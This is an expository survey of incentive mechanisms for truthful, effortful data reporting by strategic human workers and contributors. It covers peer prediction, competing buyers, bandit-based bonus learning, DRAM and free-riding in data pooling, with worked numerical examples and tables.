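In *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019) design payments for workers who can misreport both their readings and their accuracy. The buyer wants to know each worker's accuracy in order to give better readings more weight. But paying workers according to the accuracy they claim would lead everyone to claim high accuracy.

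Instead, the buyer asks each worker for a raw reading and a best guess. Together these reveal the accuracy the worker is claiming, because an accurate reading needs little adjustment towards 0. The buyer then compares the worker's best guess with another worker's raw reading and pays

c − d × (best guess − other worker's reading)²

The worker now has a reason to form the best possible guess and report it honestly. To get an effort of 2 in this example, the buyer sets d = 9 and c = 9.5. The best guess at that effort has a mean squared error of 1/3, and the other worker's reading has a variance of 1/2. The expected payment is therefore 9.5 − 9 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 2, which again just covers the effort.

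Honest effort is now an equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy, because it is a worker's best choice only if the other worker is also honest. A worker's raw reading affects someone else's pay but not their own, so they have no financial reason to report it correctly. If everyone reported 0 for both numbers, each would receive 9.50 for doing nothing, and nobody would gain by deviating.

Chen and colleagues show that the buyer can fix this by comparing every other worker with a single worker known to be honest. Honest effort then becomes a dominant strategy, and workers no longer gain by agreeing on a number. The buyer could also use one trusted measurement for the comparison. It would not have to be very accurate, since noise makes pay more erratic but does not change the best level of effort.

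The buyer still has to know the prior probability of each true value and what accuracy costs each worker. If the cost of extra accuracy falls too steeply as accuracy rises, Chen and colleagues' payments can induce only the maximum effort. Choosing whom to hire is then a form of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard, although standard methods solve many practical cases.

Relying on reported effort causes further problems when the buyer uses the data to control a system over time. In *Incentivizing Truthful Reporting from Strategic Sensors in Dynamical Systems* (Zhao and Dong, 2020), the operator relies on the effort workers report, so a false report also changes how the system behaves later. Payments designed for a single estimate generally fail to make these reports truthful, so Zhao and Dong add terms to correct for the later effects.

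### Several buyers and the same workers

A worker can sell the same reading to several buyers without extra effort. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings*, examine what happens if each buyer offers Cai and colleagues' payment. They assume a particular relation between effort and accuracy. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, extend the analysis to any σ that is decreasing, convex and smooth. The 2019 paper assumes that workers cannot falsify readings. The 2017 paper does not make this assumption, but the only falsification it analyses is adding noise to the readings some buyers receive.

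Every buyer gets equally accurate data, whatever they pay. A worker has no reason to add noise for buyers who pay less, since every payment rises with accuracy. The worker's effort depends only on the sum of the buyers' values of d.

If one buyer lowers their d, the worker makes less effort and the other buyers' deductions grow. The first buyer then has to make up the difference to keep the worker from leaving. This discourages buyers from cutting back, which might otherwise lead to too little effort because each buyer would like the others to pay for it.

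Buyers induce too much effort because each worker's pay depends on other workers' readings. Suppose Ann and Ben both sell to two buyers. If the first buyer gets Ann to work harder, the second buyer has a more accurate reading to compare with Ben's. The second buyer then deducts less from Ben's pay, so the first buyer can pay Ben less. Each buyer therefore pays for extra accuracy partly to shift costs onto the other.

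For the mean of five readings, the conditions in the 2019 paper give a simple formula. Suppose there are M identical buyers, each with a weight of 0.01 on payments and no interest in how well the others do. A lone buyer would set d = 4. With more buyers, each one's best d also includes 1/16 of the d that every other buyer offers each of the four other workers. In equilibrium,

d = 4 + d × (M − 1)/4, so d = 16/(5 − M)

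The table compares this equilibrium with the effort that minimizes total cost, which is the sum of all buyers' errors plus 0.01 times total effort. The last column shows the total cost if each buyer hired a separate group of workers.

| Buyers | Best effort per worker | Effort in equilibrium | Lowest total cost | Total cost in equilibrium | Total cost with separate workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
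| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.27 | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 4.90 | 0.346 | 0.367 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 4.47 | no equilibrium | 0.447 | – | 1.000 |

With two buyers, the waste is only about 1%. With four, workers make twice the optimal effort and the total cost is 25% too high. With five, there is no equilibrium, because every increase in d leads the other buyers to raise theirs by at least as much. For mean estimation, an equilibrium exists only if there are fewer buyers than workers.

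If workers' effort has a maximum, this escalation has to stop, and Westenbroek and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists, though different equilibria may involve different efforts. Rivalry between buyers, where each also benefits from the others' errors, reduces how much accuracy they want. When effort is unlimited, rivalry does not affect whether an equilibrium exists, as long as each buyer still wants some accuracy.

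### Who pays

Even when the equilibrium effort is unique, the buyers can divide the payments between them in infinitely many ways. In the example with two buyers, the five workers receive 16.33 in total, which just covers the cost of their effort. Equilibrium fixes the buyers' values of d but not their values of c, so they may split the total equally, or one may pay all of it while the other pays nothing on average.

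A buyer who makes all the payments loses 0.061 to error and 0.163 to payments, or about 0.22 in total, compared with 0.20 as the only customer. The other buyer gets an equally good estimate for free. The first buyer cannot drop out, because the model assumes that every buyer purchases from every worker.

Westenbroek and colleagues also consider workers who sell to only some of the buyers. If every worker sells to just one buyer and an equilibrium exists, it is unique and no effort is wasted for that assignment of workers. If even one worker sells to two buyers and an equilibrium exists, there are infinitely many. Exclusive contracts are still a poor remedy in the example, because buyers then pay for separate data when they could have used copies of the same data. Two buyers have a total cost of 0.40 with separate workers, compared with 0.286 when they share workers.

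### How much is lost

The usual measure of this loss is the price of anarchy, the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For unlimited effort, Westenbroek and colleagues prove that it equals 1 only if no worker's pay depends on how accurate the other workers are. Linear regression never meets this condition when buyers use leave-one-out payments.

The loss can be much larger than in the table. In the example from the 2017 paper, two buyers each fit a straight line to readings from two workers. As the workers' measurement points move closer together, the line becomes harder to estimate and the price of anarchy grows without limit. However, the example does not quite fit Cai and colleagues' method, because removing one of the two readings leaves only one, which is not enough to determine a line.

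Westenbroek and colleagues suggest more complex payments or a trusted third party to arrange the purchases. In the two-buyer example, a third party could buy for both buyers with a single payment rule. Setting d = 8 would produce the best effort of 2.83 per worker, and the buyers would only have to agree on how to split the bill of 14.14. Comparing every reading with a trusted measurement would also remove the waste, because one worker's accuracy would no longer affect another's pay, but it would not settle how to split the bill.

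## Learning how much to pay when the true answers are never revealed

Cai and colleagues' payments reward workers who all report the same number without measuring anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove this reward for yes-or-no questions. The buyer can calculate payments under their scheme without knowing the true answers, but still has to decide how much to pay. Later researchers have studied how to learn this amount from the workers' answers.

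### Paying for agreement beyond chance

The simplest form of peer prediction, called output agreement, pays workers a bonus when their answer matches another worker's. Suppose workers decide whether images are clean or offensive, 90% of the images are clean, and a careful worker is right 80% of the time about either kind. Two careful workers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. But a worker who always says "clean" without looking matches a careful worker 74% of the time, because that is how often careful workers say "clean", and if all workers do this, they always get the bonus.

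Dasgupta and Ghosh correct for this by using answers to other tasks. In the simplest version, Ann and Ben both label image 1, only Ann labels image 2, and only Ben labels image 3. Ann's score for image 1 is

(1 if they agree on image 1) − (1 if Ann's answer for image 2 equals Ben's answer for image 3)

Images 2 and 3 are unrelated, so a match between those answers reflects only how often Ann and Ben each say "clean". If both always say "clean", the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If Ben is careful and Ann always says "clean", they match 74% of the time on image 1 and 74% across images 2 and 3, so her average score is 0. She also averages 0 if she answers by tossing a coin, whatever the coin's bias.

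If both are careful, they match 68% of the time on image 1 but only 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time across images 2 and 3. Ann's average score is then 0.065. In general, if Ann is right with probability p, Ben is right with probability q and a share s of the images is clean, it is

2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × s × (1 − s)

This is zero if either of them guesses, since a guesser is right half the time. As long as Ben does better than guessing, Ann's score rises with her own accuracy. So she does best by looking as carefully as she can, and the buyer does not need to know how accurate that makes her.

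The buyer multiplies the score by a bonus B. If looking carefully costs a worker 10 cents per image, B must be large enough that the average payment covers this cost.

| Share of clean images | Match rate on the same image | Match rate on different images | Average score | Smallest bonus that covers 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 0.180 | $0.56 |
| 90% | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 | $1.54 |
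| 99% | 68% | 67.3% | 0.007 | $14.03 |

When offensive images are rare, honest workers' answers match only slightly more often on the same image than on different ones. The buyer therefore needs to know roughly how unbalanced the answers could be. A large bonus makes individual payments vary much more, although the average payment is 10 cents in every row.

Some scores are negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score, which rules out negative payments without changing anyone's incentives. With balanced images, the buyer would then pay about 66 cents on average for 10 cents of effort.

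The payment also depends on how the buyer assigns tasks. Each answer must count as much in the subtraction for other tasks as it does towards agreement on its own task. If Ann knew that her answer for image 1 would never enter a subtraction, she would do better to say "clean" and match Ben 74% of the time. Workers also must not be able to tell on which tasks their partners are likely to be less accurate, because they could then save their effort for the other tasks.

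### The equilibria that remain

Honest effort is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays workers more, provided they cannot tell tasks apart before looking at them. In another equilibrium, everyone guesses, and nobody gains by being the only one to look because there is no informed answer to agree with. In a third, everyone looks carefully but reports the opposite of what they saw, and they earn exactly as much as honest workers. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this third equilibrium unnatural and risky, since it can pay less if some people are always honest.

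A few trusted raters, such as teaching assistants in a course where students grade each other, can eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. Neither the workers nor the buyer needs to know who these raters are, because any chance of being compared with one gives workers some reason to look at the task instead of guessing.

The reason to look carefully may be weak, however. Suppose half the images are clean, and trusted raters are right 80% of the time and supply 5% of the comparisons. If all the other workers guess, looking carefully raises a worker's average score by only 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009. For that increase to earn the worker 10 cents, the buyer must offer a bonus of about 11 dollars per point. Once everyone is honest, the buyer pays each worker about 2 dollars per image at that rate.

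In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen describe a cleverer form of collusion. If all workers see the same numbered list of tasks, they can agree to answer "no" to odd-numbered tasks and "yes" to even-numbered ones. They then always match on the same task but only half the time on different tasks, which gives them a score of 0.5. Honest workers could reach that score only if they never made a mistake.

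Liu and Chen address this by giving workers different sets of tasks and shuffling the numbers. This does not help if workers can coordinate on something in the task itself. For example, they could call every dark image offensive, which takes only a glance and would earn them the same high score if half the images were dark. The guarantee that honesty earns the most depends on the assumption that workers who make no effort learn nothing about a task.

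### Finding the right bonus

Dasgupta and Ghosh's buyer must know the cost of effort to choose the bonus, whereas Liu and Chen's buyer learns the best bonus over many rounds. Each worker has a new private cost for every task, and the buyer does not know how these costs are distributed. A worker who makes an effort answers correctly with probability p_H. Without effort, the probability falls to p_L, which is still above one half. The buyer knows only a lower bound on p_L.

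Workers receive a small base payment plus a bonus of B times Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. The buyer takes a majority vote on each task and looks for the B that best balances accuracy against payments.

In equilibrium, workers make an effort whenever their cost is below some threshold. The threshold depends on the other workers, because a careful answer is more likely to match if the partner is also accurate. When half the images are clean, making an effort raises a worker's expected payment by

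B × (p_H − p_L) × (2p̄ − 1)

where p̄ is the average accuracy of the other workers. The threshold is the cost that equals this amount. Liu and Chen prove that there is exactly one such threshold above zero if higher costs are no more common than lower ones.

Suppose p_H is 0.9, p_L is 0.6 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 27 cents. Three workers label each image, and a correct final label is worth 5 dollars to the buyer.

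| Bonus | Cost threshold | Accuracy of one label | Match rate | Accuracy of the majority | Value minus bonuses, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 4.5 cents | 65% | 54.5% | 71.8% | $3.52 |
| $0.75 | 9 cents | 70% | 58% | 78.4% | $3.74 |
| $1.00 | 18 cents | 80% | 68% | 89.6% | $3.94 |
| $1.125 | 27 cents | 90% | 82% | 97.2% | $3.78 |

Raising the bonus from 75 cents to 1 dollar doubles the threshold, because each worker's effort makes effort more worthwhile for the others. Of these four bonuses, 1 dollar is best. At 1.125 dollars every worker makes an effort on every image, but the extra accuracy is worth less than it costs.

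The buyer cannot see the thresholds or the accuracies, but can count how often two workers match. If both are right with probability p̄, the match rate is m = p̄² + (1 − p̄)², and solving for p̄ gives

p̄ = ½ + ½√(2m − 1)

A match rate of 68% therefore implies an accuracy of either 80% or 20%. The buyer rules out 20% by assuming that workers do better than guessing.

This estimate is sensitive to measurement error when accuracy is low. If the true match rate is 50% and the buyer measures 50.5%, the estimated accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. Near a match rate of 68%, the same half-point error changes the estimate by only about 0.4 points. The formula also requires workers to make mistakes independently. If everyone mislabels some of the same images, workers match on the wrong answer and the buyer overestimates their accuracy.

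Collusion would distort the estimate even more. If workers always say "clean", subtracting chance agreement protects the payments by giving them a score of zero, but the formula still puts their accuracy at 100% because their answers always match. A buyer could notice the problem, because truly accurate workers would have high scores as well as a high match rate.

To learn over T rounds, the buyer divides the range of possible bonuses into about T^(1/4) levels and tests each one on the order of √T × log T times. In all other rounds, the buyer offers the level that looks best so far. The buyer loses value by testing poor bonuses, by misjudging accuracy and by skipping the bonuses between the levels. With these choices, each of these losses and the total regret are of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

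Regret per round therefore falls slowly, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Over a million rounds, the formulas give 32 bonus levels and about 13,800 tests of each, so the buyer would use around 44% of the rounds for testing.

### Workers who look ahead

Workers who expect to return have a reason to mislead the buyer. They could convince the buyer that only a high bonus produces accurate labels by making little effort when the bonus is low.

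Liu and Chen prevent this by randomly splitting the workers into two groups. The buyer calculates each worker's pay by comparing their answers with those of others in the same group, but chooses each group's bonus using the match rates in the other group. The buyer also fixes the schedule of tests in advance. A worker's answers therefore can't affect the bonuses that worker is offered later, so each worker does best to treat every round as if it were the only one.

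Workers could still agree to withhold effort until the bonus is higher than they need. Liu and Chen show that this agreement is not an equilibrium. In the example, if everyone else withholds effort at a bonus of 1 dollar, they are still right 60% of the time. A worker who makes an effort then gains 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 dollars, or 6 cents, and so breaks the agreement on any task where effort costs less than that. The argument assumes that the others do not punish the worker in later rounds.

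An earlier version of the mechanism, in *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016), relies on workers' reported costs. It uses output agreement and assumes that the buyer already knows how accurate workers are with and without effort. In test rounds, the buyer draws a random cutoff. Workers who reported a cost below it can earn a bonus by matching another worker's answer. The others enter a lottery for the bonus, with odds that do not depend on their answers.

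A worker who overstates their cost can make the buyer offer larger bonuses to other workers, who then work harder and become easier to match. But overstating also makes the lottery more likely, which discourages large exaggerations. In equilibrium, workers' reports are only approximately honest, with errors that shrink over time.

Regret in this version is of order T^(2/3) log T, which grows more slowly than T^(3/4). Each reported cost helps the buyer evaluate every possible bonus, whereas a match rate helps evaluate only one. However, workers have to answer an extra question, and Liu and Chen acknowledge that workers can again earn the most by all giving the same answer.

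### Workers who do not play the equilibrium

Real workers may not calculate thresholds at all. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen also consider workers who each respond to the bonus in their own way. If the group is large, the buyer can first estimate its average accuracy p̄ from the overall match rate, then estimate each person's accuracy as

(that person's match rate + p̄ − 1) / (2p̄ − 1)

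In a group with an average accuracy of 80%, someone who matches others 74% of the time must be right about 90% of the time. Regret is still of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. But the calculation assumes that each person's response to a given bonus is fixed, so it does not cover workers who are still learning which responses pay best.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest long-run reward, is one way to handle such workers. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses it to choose the size of the bonus at each step. The program estimates the true labels and each worker's accuracy from all the answers together, and pays workers according to the estimated probability that they were right. Pay varies less this way than when it depends on comparing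 a worker's answers with those of one randomly chosen partner.

The program needs a good estimate of overall accuracy because accuracy is part of the reward it is designed to maximize. When Hu and colleagues mixed random answers into a real dataset of language judgements, two standard estimation methods overstated accuracy by as much as 45 percentage points. Their own method was much less biased, though its guarantee holds only if most workers are honest.

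They tested the program on simulated groups of ten workers who labelled 100 tasks at each of 28 steps. With perfectly rational workers, its total value to the buyer was 27.2, slightly below the 27.6 from the best constant bonus. With workers who gradually adjusted their behaviour to what had paid off, it reached 15.7, compared with 11.7 for the best constant bonus. The researchers also tried all 16,384 schedules that could change the bonus only every four steps, and the best of these reached 17.5. They estimated the highest possible value at around 18.5. The program found a good policy within 100 repetitions of the 28 steps, or up to 280,000 tasks.

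Hu and colleagues also prove that honest effort is a worker's best long-run choice if the available bonuses are far enough apart. No single worker can then distort the estimates enough to make the program switch from one bonus to another.

### Paying with future work

Workers may also differ in skill, in which case the buyer can reward good ones with more tasks. Gong's *Incentivizing Quality-based Data Crowdsourcing* studies workers who all have the same cost of effort but differ in how accurate they are when they try. If the buyer checks their answers against its own, only workers above a certain accuracy make an effort. For example, with a bonus of 1 dollar for a match, an effort cost of 12 cents and a buyer who is right 80% of the time, a worker who would otherwise guess makes an effort only if it makes them right at least 70% of the time.

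Gong's buyer then learns who is most accurate and gives that worker the later tasks. The threshold strategy remains an approximate equilibrium, but the analysis assumes that workers decide only once whether to make an effort.

In *A Bandit Framework for Strategic Regression*, Liu and Chen let workers change their effort from round to round. Their scheme, mentioned earlier, pays a flat fee for each number and gives more work to accurate workers. As in Cai and colleagues' model, the buyer knows how effort affects accuracy.

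Their method, SR-UCB, adapts a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here each worker takes the place of a machine. In round t, a worker who has supplied n numbers so far has the index

average of [a − b × (worker's number − prediction)²] + k√(log t / n)

where a, b and k are positive constants. The prediction comes from a regression fitted only to other workers' data. The second term gives the benefit of the doubt to workers the buyer has seen little of. Everyone whose index is close enough to the highest one gets a task in the next round, and the buyer demands closer scores as data accumulates.

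The fee is the cost of the effort the buyer wants plus a small margin γ. Suppose the effort costs 2, the fee is 2.10 and there are 1,000 rounds. A worker who always makes the effort gains 0.10 per round, or 100 in total. A worker who makes no effort gains 2.10 per round, which adds up to more than 100 only if the buyer takes more than 47 rounds to drop them.

Small reductions in effort are harder to detect. By a rough calculation, if a worker saves Δ per task, the buyer needs about log T / Δ² tasks to notice, and the worker saves about log T / Δ in that time. With a margin of order √(log T / T), honest work over T rounds is worth more than this saving whenever Δ exceeds the margin. The buyer may never notice a smaller reduction, but it gains the worker very little.

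Liu and Chen prove that exerting the desired effort is an approximate equilibrium: over T rounds, no worker can gain more than order √(log T / T) per round by deviating. For a million rounds, that is about 0.004, ignoring constants. The buyer's margin above the cost of effort can shrink at the same rate, so the buyer eventually pays little more than that cost.

When workers differ in skill, the best one needs to work only hard enough to match the second best. Liu and Chen therefore base the fee on the effort the second-best worker needs to reach the desired accuracy. The best worker reaches it with less effort, so the fee more than compensates them for their work.

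Because the index compares workers only with each other, they can also all be lazy together. Their scores stay close, everyone keeps getting work, and this too is an approximate equilibrium. To remove this equilibrium, the buyer occasionally withholds a task from workers who qualify together but never from one who qualifies alone. Someone who works harder than a lazy group then gets more tasks. Small shortfalls, about the size of the margin, can still remain.

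### Keeping the scores private

Publishing the indexes reveals information about the workers' data, because each worker's data affects their own index directly and everyone else's through the fitted regression. Adding fresh noise to every published index would not prevent this, because an observer could average the noise away over many rounds unless it was large enough to make the indexes useless.

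Liu and Chen's private variant adds noise to sums over blocks of rounds and reuses those sums. In round 13, for example, it combines the noisy sums for rounds 1 to 8, rounds 9 to 12 and round 13. Over T rounds, each piece of data enters only about log T noisy sums, and the buyer can publish an index every round. The variant satisfies a slightly relaxed form of differential privacy with ε of order 1/log T, so the privacy loss shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

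The guarantee about effort becomes much weaker, because the most a worker can gain by deviating is now of order log⁶T / √T per round. Ignoring constants, this is about 7,000 for a million rounds, far more than any plausible fee, and it falls below 1 only after roughly 10²⁰ rounds. The proof shows that privacy and incentives are compatible in the long run, but it does not guarantee this for a dataset of realistic size.

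### Learning how workers' answers are related

A buyer who knows how workers' answers are related can often pay them exactly what their effort costs, even without knowing the true answers. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) study a buyer who has to learn how the answers are related. The buyer already knows the cost of looking at a task, which is the same for every worker.

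In their example, two workers label pictures as cats or tigers. Half the pictures show each animal, both workers are right 90% of the time, and looking costs 0.1. Honest workers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The best payment is 5/32 when they match and −5/32 when they do not. An honest worker receives

(0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1

on average, which just covers the cost. If the other worker is honest, someone who answers without looking receives 0 on average, and someone who looks and then lies receives −0.1.

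This payment is too small if workers are less accurate than the buyer assumed. If they are right only 80% of the time, they match with probability 0.68, and honest work earns an average of 0.056, which is too little to justify the effort. Payments of ±1 would keep honest work worthwhile down to an accuracy of about 66%, but they cost the buyer an average of 0.64 per label at 90% accuracy. A buyer who knows only that accuracy is between 80% and 90% could pay ±0.28, which just compensates workers for their effort at 80% accuracy and costs an average of 0.18 per label at 90%.

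Han and colleagues' mechanism, called DRAM, applies this idea repeatedly. The buyer uses past reports to estimate how likely a worker is to give each answer, given another worker's answer. The buyer then chooses payments that keep honesty optimal for any probabilities within a safety margin of the estimate. These payments stay fixed for a block of rounds, after which the buyer updates the estimate and reduces the margin. Each block is twice as long as the one before.

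The buyer needs honest reports in every round because it calculates each set of payments from earlier reports. If one set gave workers a reason to lie, their lies would distort the next estimate and could make the next payments worse. DRAM keeps honesty optimal in every round with a probability that the buyer can set close to 1.

The margin after t rounds is of order 1/√t, so the total overpayment to N workers over T rounds is of order N√T, up to logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism that keeps workers honest with high probability can do better in the worst case. Liu and Chen's T^(3/4) rate is not directly comparable, because their buyer must also learn how much effort is worth buying from workers with unknown costs.

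DRAM does need some true answers at the beginning. The safety margin works only if the initial estimate is good enough, so the buyer first pays workers for matching an outside expert's labels. The length of this phase grows extremely slowly with T, but it can still be long. In a simulation with three workers, three possible labels and a million rounds, this phase took on the order of 100,000 rounds. Each expert label cost 3, ten times what a worker spent on looking.

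Han and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times with honest workers and found that none of them could have gained by lying or guessing. Honesty was always better by at least 0.07 per round.

Honesty is an equilibrium under the mechanism, but not the best-paid one. In the example with cats and tigers, two workers who always say "cat" each receive 5/32 per picture for no effort, while honest workers only break even. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment would give nothing to the two who always say "cat".

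DRAM also assumes that workers care only about the current round. A worker who looked ahead could gain by being careless for a while. If one worker's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the match rate would fall to 74%, and a buyer who took this as permanent would raise that worker's payments to about ±0.21, even without a safety margin. The worker could then be careful again and receive 0.13 per label for an effort that costs 0.1. Liu and Chen's two groups prevent this by setting each worker's bonus from other people's answers, which works because they assume all workers are equally accurate. But DRAM tailors payments to each worker's own accuracy, which the buyer cannot learn from anyone else's answers.

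## Contributors who want the estimate themselves

Hospitals studying the same disease, or firms researching the same market, may share data because each wants the estimate from the pooled data. They therefore care about accuracy without being paid to. But each would rather let the others collect the data. If the designer of a sharing scheme has no money to pay them for collecting it, the only reward available is access to the data.

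### Free-riding

Suppose every contributor can take readings of the same unknown mean, and each reading has a variance of 1 and costs 0.01. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy define each contributor's penalty as the expected squared error of that contributor's estimate plus the cost of the readings he or she takes. Taking n readings alone gives a penalty of 1/n + 0.01n. This is smallest at n = 10, where it is 0.2, so four contributors who work alone have a total penalty of 0.8.

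If the four share everything, each has an error of 1/N, where N is the total number of readings. One more reading lowers a contributor's own error by about 1/N², which is worth the cost of 0.01 only while N is below 10. In equilibrium the group therefore collects 10 readings in total, the same number one person would collect alone. The total penalty is 4 × 0.1 for the errors plus 0.1 for collecting the readings, or 0.5.

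But each reading helps all four contributors, so the group should keep taking readings until 4/N² falls to 0.01, at N = 20. The total penalty is then 0.4, or 0.10 each if everyone takes 5 readings. This is not an equilibrium, because someone who took none while the others took 5 each would have an error of 1/15 and no costs, for a penalty of 0.067.

The equilibrium also doesn't determine who takes the readings. One person may take all 10 and end up no better off than alone, while the other three get the same estimate without taking any.

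A larger group makes the problem worse, since the equilibrium total stays at 10 readings however many people would benefit from more.

| Contributors | Total penalty, working alone | Pooling, in equilibrium | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 2.0 |

### When contributors choose how precise to be

In this example, the tenth reading costs as much as the first. Free-riding is less severe if each additional unit of precision costs a contributor more than the last, because everyone can then provide a little at low cost. Roussillon and colleagues study this case. In their model, each contributor supplies one number and chooses its precision λ, which is one over its variance. The cost may be effort, or a loss of privacy for someone who could otherwise add noise to the number before disclosing it.

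Take the mean, with a cost of λ². The best estimate weights each number by its precision, and its variance is one over the sum of all the precisions. A contributor who raises λ slightly adds to their cost at a rate of 2λ and lowers the variance at a rate of 1/(sum)². With n identical contributors the sum is nλ, so in equilibrium

2λ = 1/(nλ)², which gives λ ≈ 0.79 / n^(2/3)

The variance is 1/(nλ), or about 1.26 / n^(1/3). Eight times as many contributors only halve it.

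| Contributors | Precision of each | Variance in equilibrium | Variance if precision stayed at 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.020 |
| 512 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |

Someone planning a study this way would need 64 times as many participants to halve the typical error, instead of the usual four.

Free-riding causes only part of the slowdown. A group that minimized its total cost would also ask less of each person as it grew, and its variance would fall as 1.26 / n^(2/3). Roussillon and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs, the total cost in equilibrium is at most n^(1/3) times the lowest possible. For the mean of 1,000 numbers, this bound is 10 and the actual ratio is about 6.7.

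With a cost of λ^p, the variance falls as n^(−(p−1)/(p+1)). This rate is n^(−1/2) for p = 3 and approaches the usual 1/n only when p is very large. For p = 1, the variance does not fall as n grows. This is the case in the pooling example, where the group never provides more than ten readings, which amount to a precision of 10.

The same rates hold for linear regression, where contributors also differ in features such as age and do not know each other's features when they choose their precision. Contributors' costs may differ too. Suppose that multiplying precision by a factor a multiplies each contributor's cost by at least a² and at most a³, and that all costs stay within fixed limits. The mean squared error then falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3) and no faster than n^(−5/9). Roussillon and colleagues do not know whether the gap between the two rates is real or an artefact of the proof.

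Generalized least squares, which weights each data point by its precision, is the best linear unbiased estimator when precisions are fixed. It may no longer be best when contributors react to the estimator, but switching to another linear unbiased estimator reduces the error only by a constant factor.

Ordinary least squares, which weights everyone equally, has the same rate and does not need contributors to disclose their precision. However, one contributor with very high costs can make its estimate much less precise. In a simple average of 100 numbers, a single contributor whose costs were a million times everyone else's would double the variance. With precision weights, that contributor would have little effect on the variance.

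To get a faster rate, the analyst would have to change what contributors gain from precision. Roussillon and colleagues note that payments could do this in theory, but the analyst would need detailed knowledge of each contributor's costs and possibly an enormous budget.

### Returning noisier data to people who disagree

A group that shares readings can also make access to the data conditional on contributing. If contributors could withhold readings but not invent them, the group could achieve the lowest possible total penalty by giving nothing back to anyone who submits less than their share of the optimal total. With 25 contributors, the optimal total is 50 readings, so each share is 2.

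A contributor who can invent data defeats this rule by submitting two made-up numbers, collecting the other 48 readings and leaving the made-up numbers out of their own estimate. The other 24 contributors do not know which numbers to leave out.

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy's mechanism does not count readings. It gives each contributor the others' data with added noise, and the noise grows with the gap between that contributor's submission and a sample of the others' data. With 25 contributors, the steps for one of them, say Ann, are:

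1. Ann submits her readings. The mechanism picks 2 of the others' 48 readings at random and sets them aside.
2. It squares the gap between Ann's average and the average of those 2 readings, then multiplies the result by a constant, here about 2.8.
3. It adds random noise with that variance to each of the other 46 readings.
4. Ann receives the 2 clean readings, the 46 noisy ones and the variance of the noise.
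5. She averages everything, including her own readings, and weights each number by one over its variance.

The more readings Ann takes, the closer her average tends to be to the truth, and so to the others' readings. Her penalty below is calculated from Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy's formula, assuming everyone else takes 2 readings and submits them honestly.

| Readings Ann takes | Her penalty |
|---|---|
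| 0 | up to 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.077 |

If she takes no readings, she has to guess what to submit. The true mean could be anywhere, so her guess may be so far off that the noisy readings become useless and only the 2 clean ones help her. Taking one reading and inventing another does not help either, because the mechanism uses only her average, and an invented number cannot bring that average closer to the true mean.

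The proof first shows that, for any number of readings, Ann gets the smallest worst-case error by submitting them unchanged and using the weighted average. The constant in step 2 then makes 2 the best number to take. The weighting matters because a designer who expected Ann to use a simple average would add less noise, and she could then benefit from taking fewer readings and using the weighted average.

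Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that honest collection is an equilibrium, that no contributor is worse off in it than working alone, and that the total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible. In the example, the total penalty is about 1.85, compared with 1.0 for the optimum, 2.6 for plain pooling and 5.0 for working alone.

The noise makes good data less accurate even when everyone is honest, so the mechanism is worth using only in larger groups. For four or fewer contributors, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy pool the data instead. Their formula implies that pooling is still slightly better for eight, at 1.59 times the optimum compared with 1.65 for the mechanism. As the group grows, the mechanism's ratio to the optimum approaches 2, while pooling's grows without limit.

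If contributors have to use whatever estimate the mechanism gives them, the total penalty can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes. This might apply when a server installs a trained model directly on people's devices.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The mechanism assumes that everyone knows the variance of a reading. A designer who gets the variance wrong chooses the wrong constant, which affects how many readings people take. Lying is still not worthwhile, because the first part of the proof works for any constant.

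Prior knowledge of the mean is a greater threat to honesty. If everyone knew beforehand that the mean was normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1, Ann would do best to move each of her two readings a third of the way towards 0 before submitting them. Workers can manipulate Cai and colleagues' payments in the same way.

The exact guarantee also requires the readings to be normally distributed. For other distributions with bounded variance, including readings with several components, honest collection is only an approximate equilibrium, and the factor becomes 2 plus a term of order 1/m, where m is the number of contributors.

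Even then, the mechanism checks only averages, so a contributor could submit many copies of their own average and pass as easily as with the original readings. This does no harm if the group wants only the mean, but the copies would be useless for training a model that needs the full range of the data.

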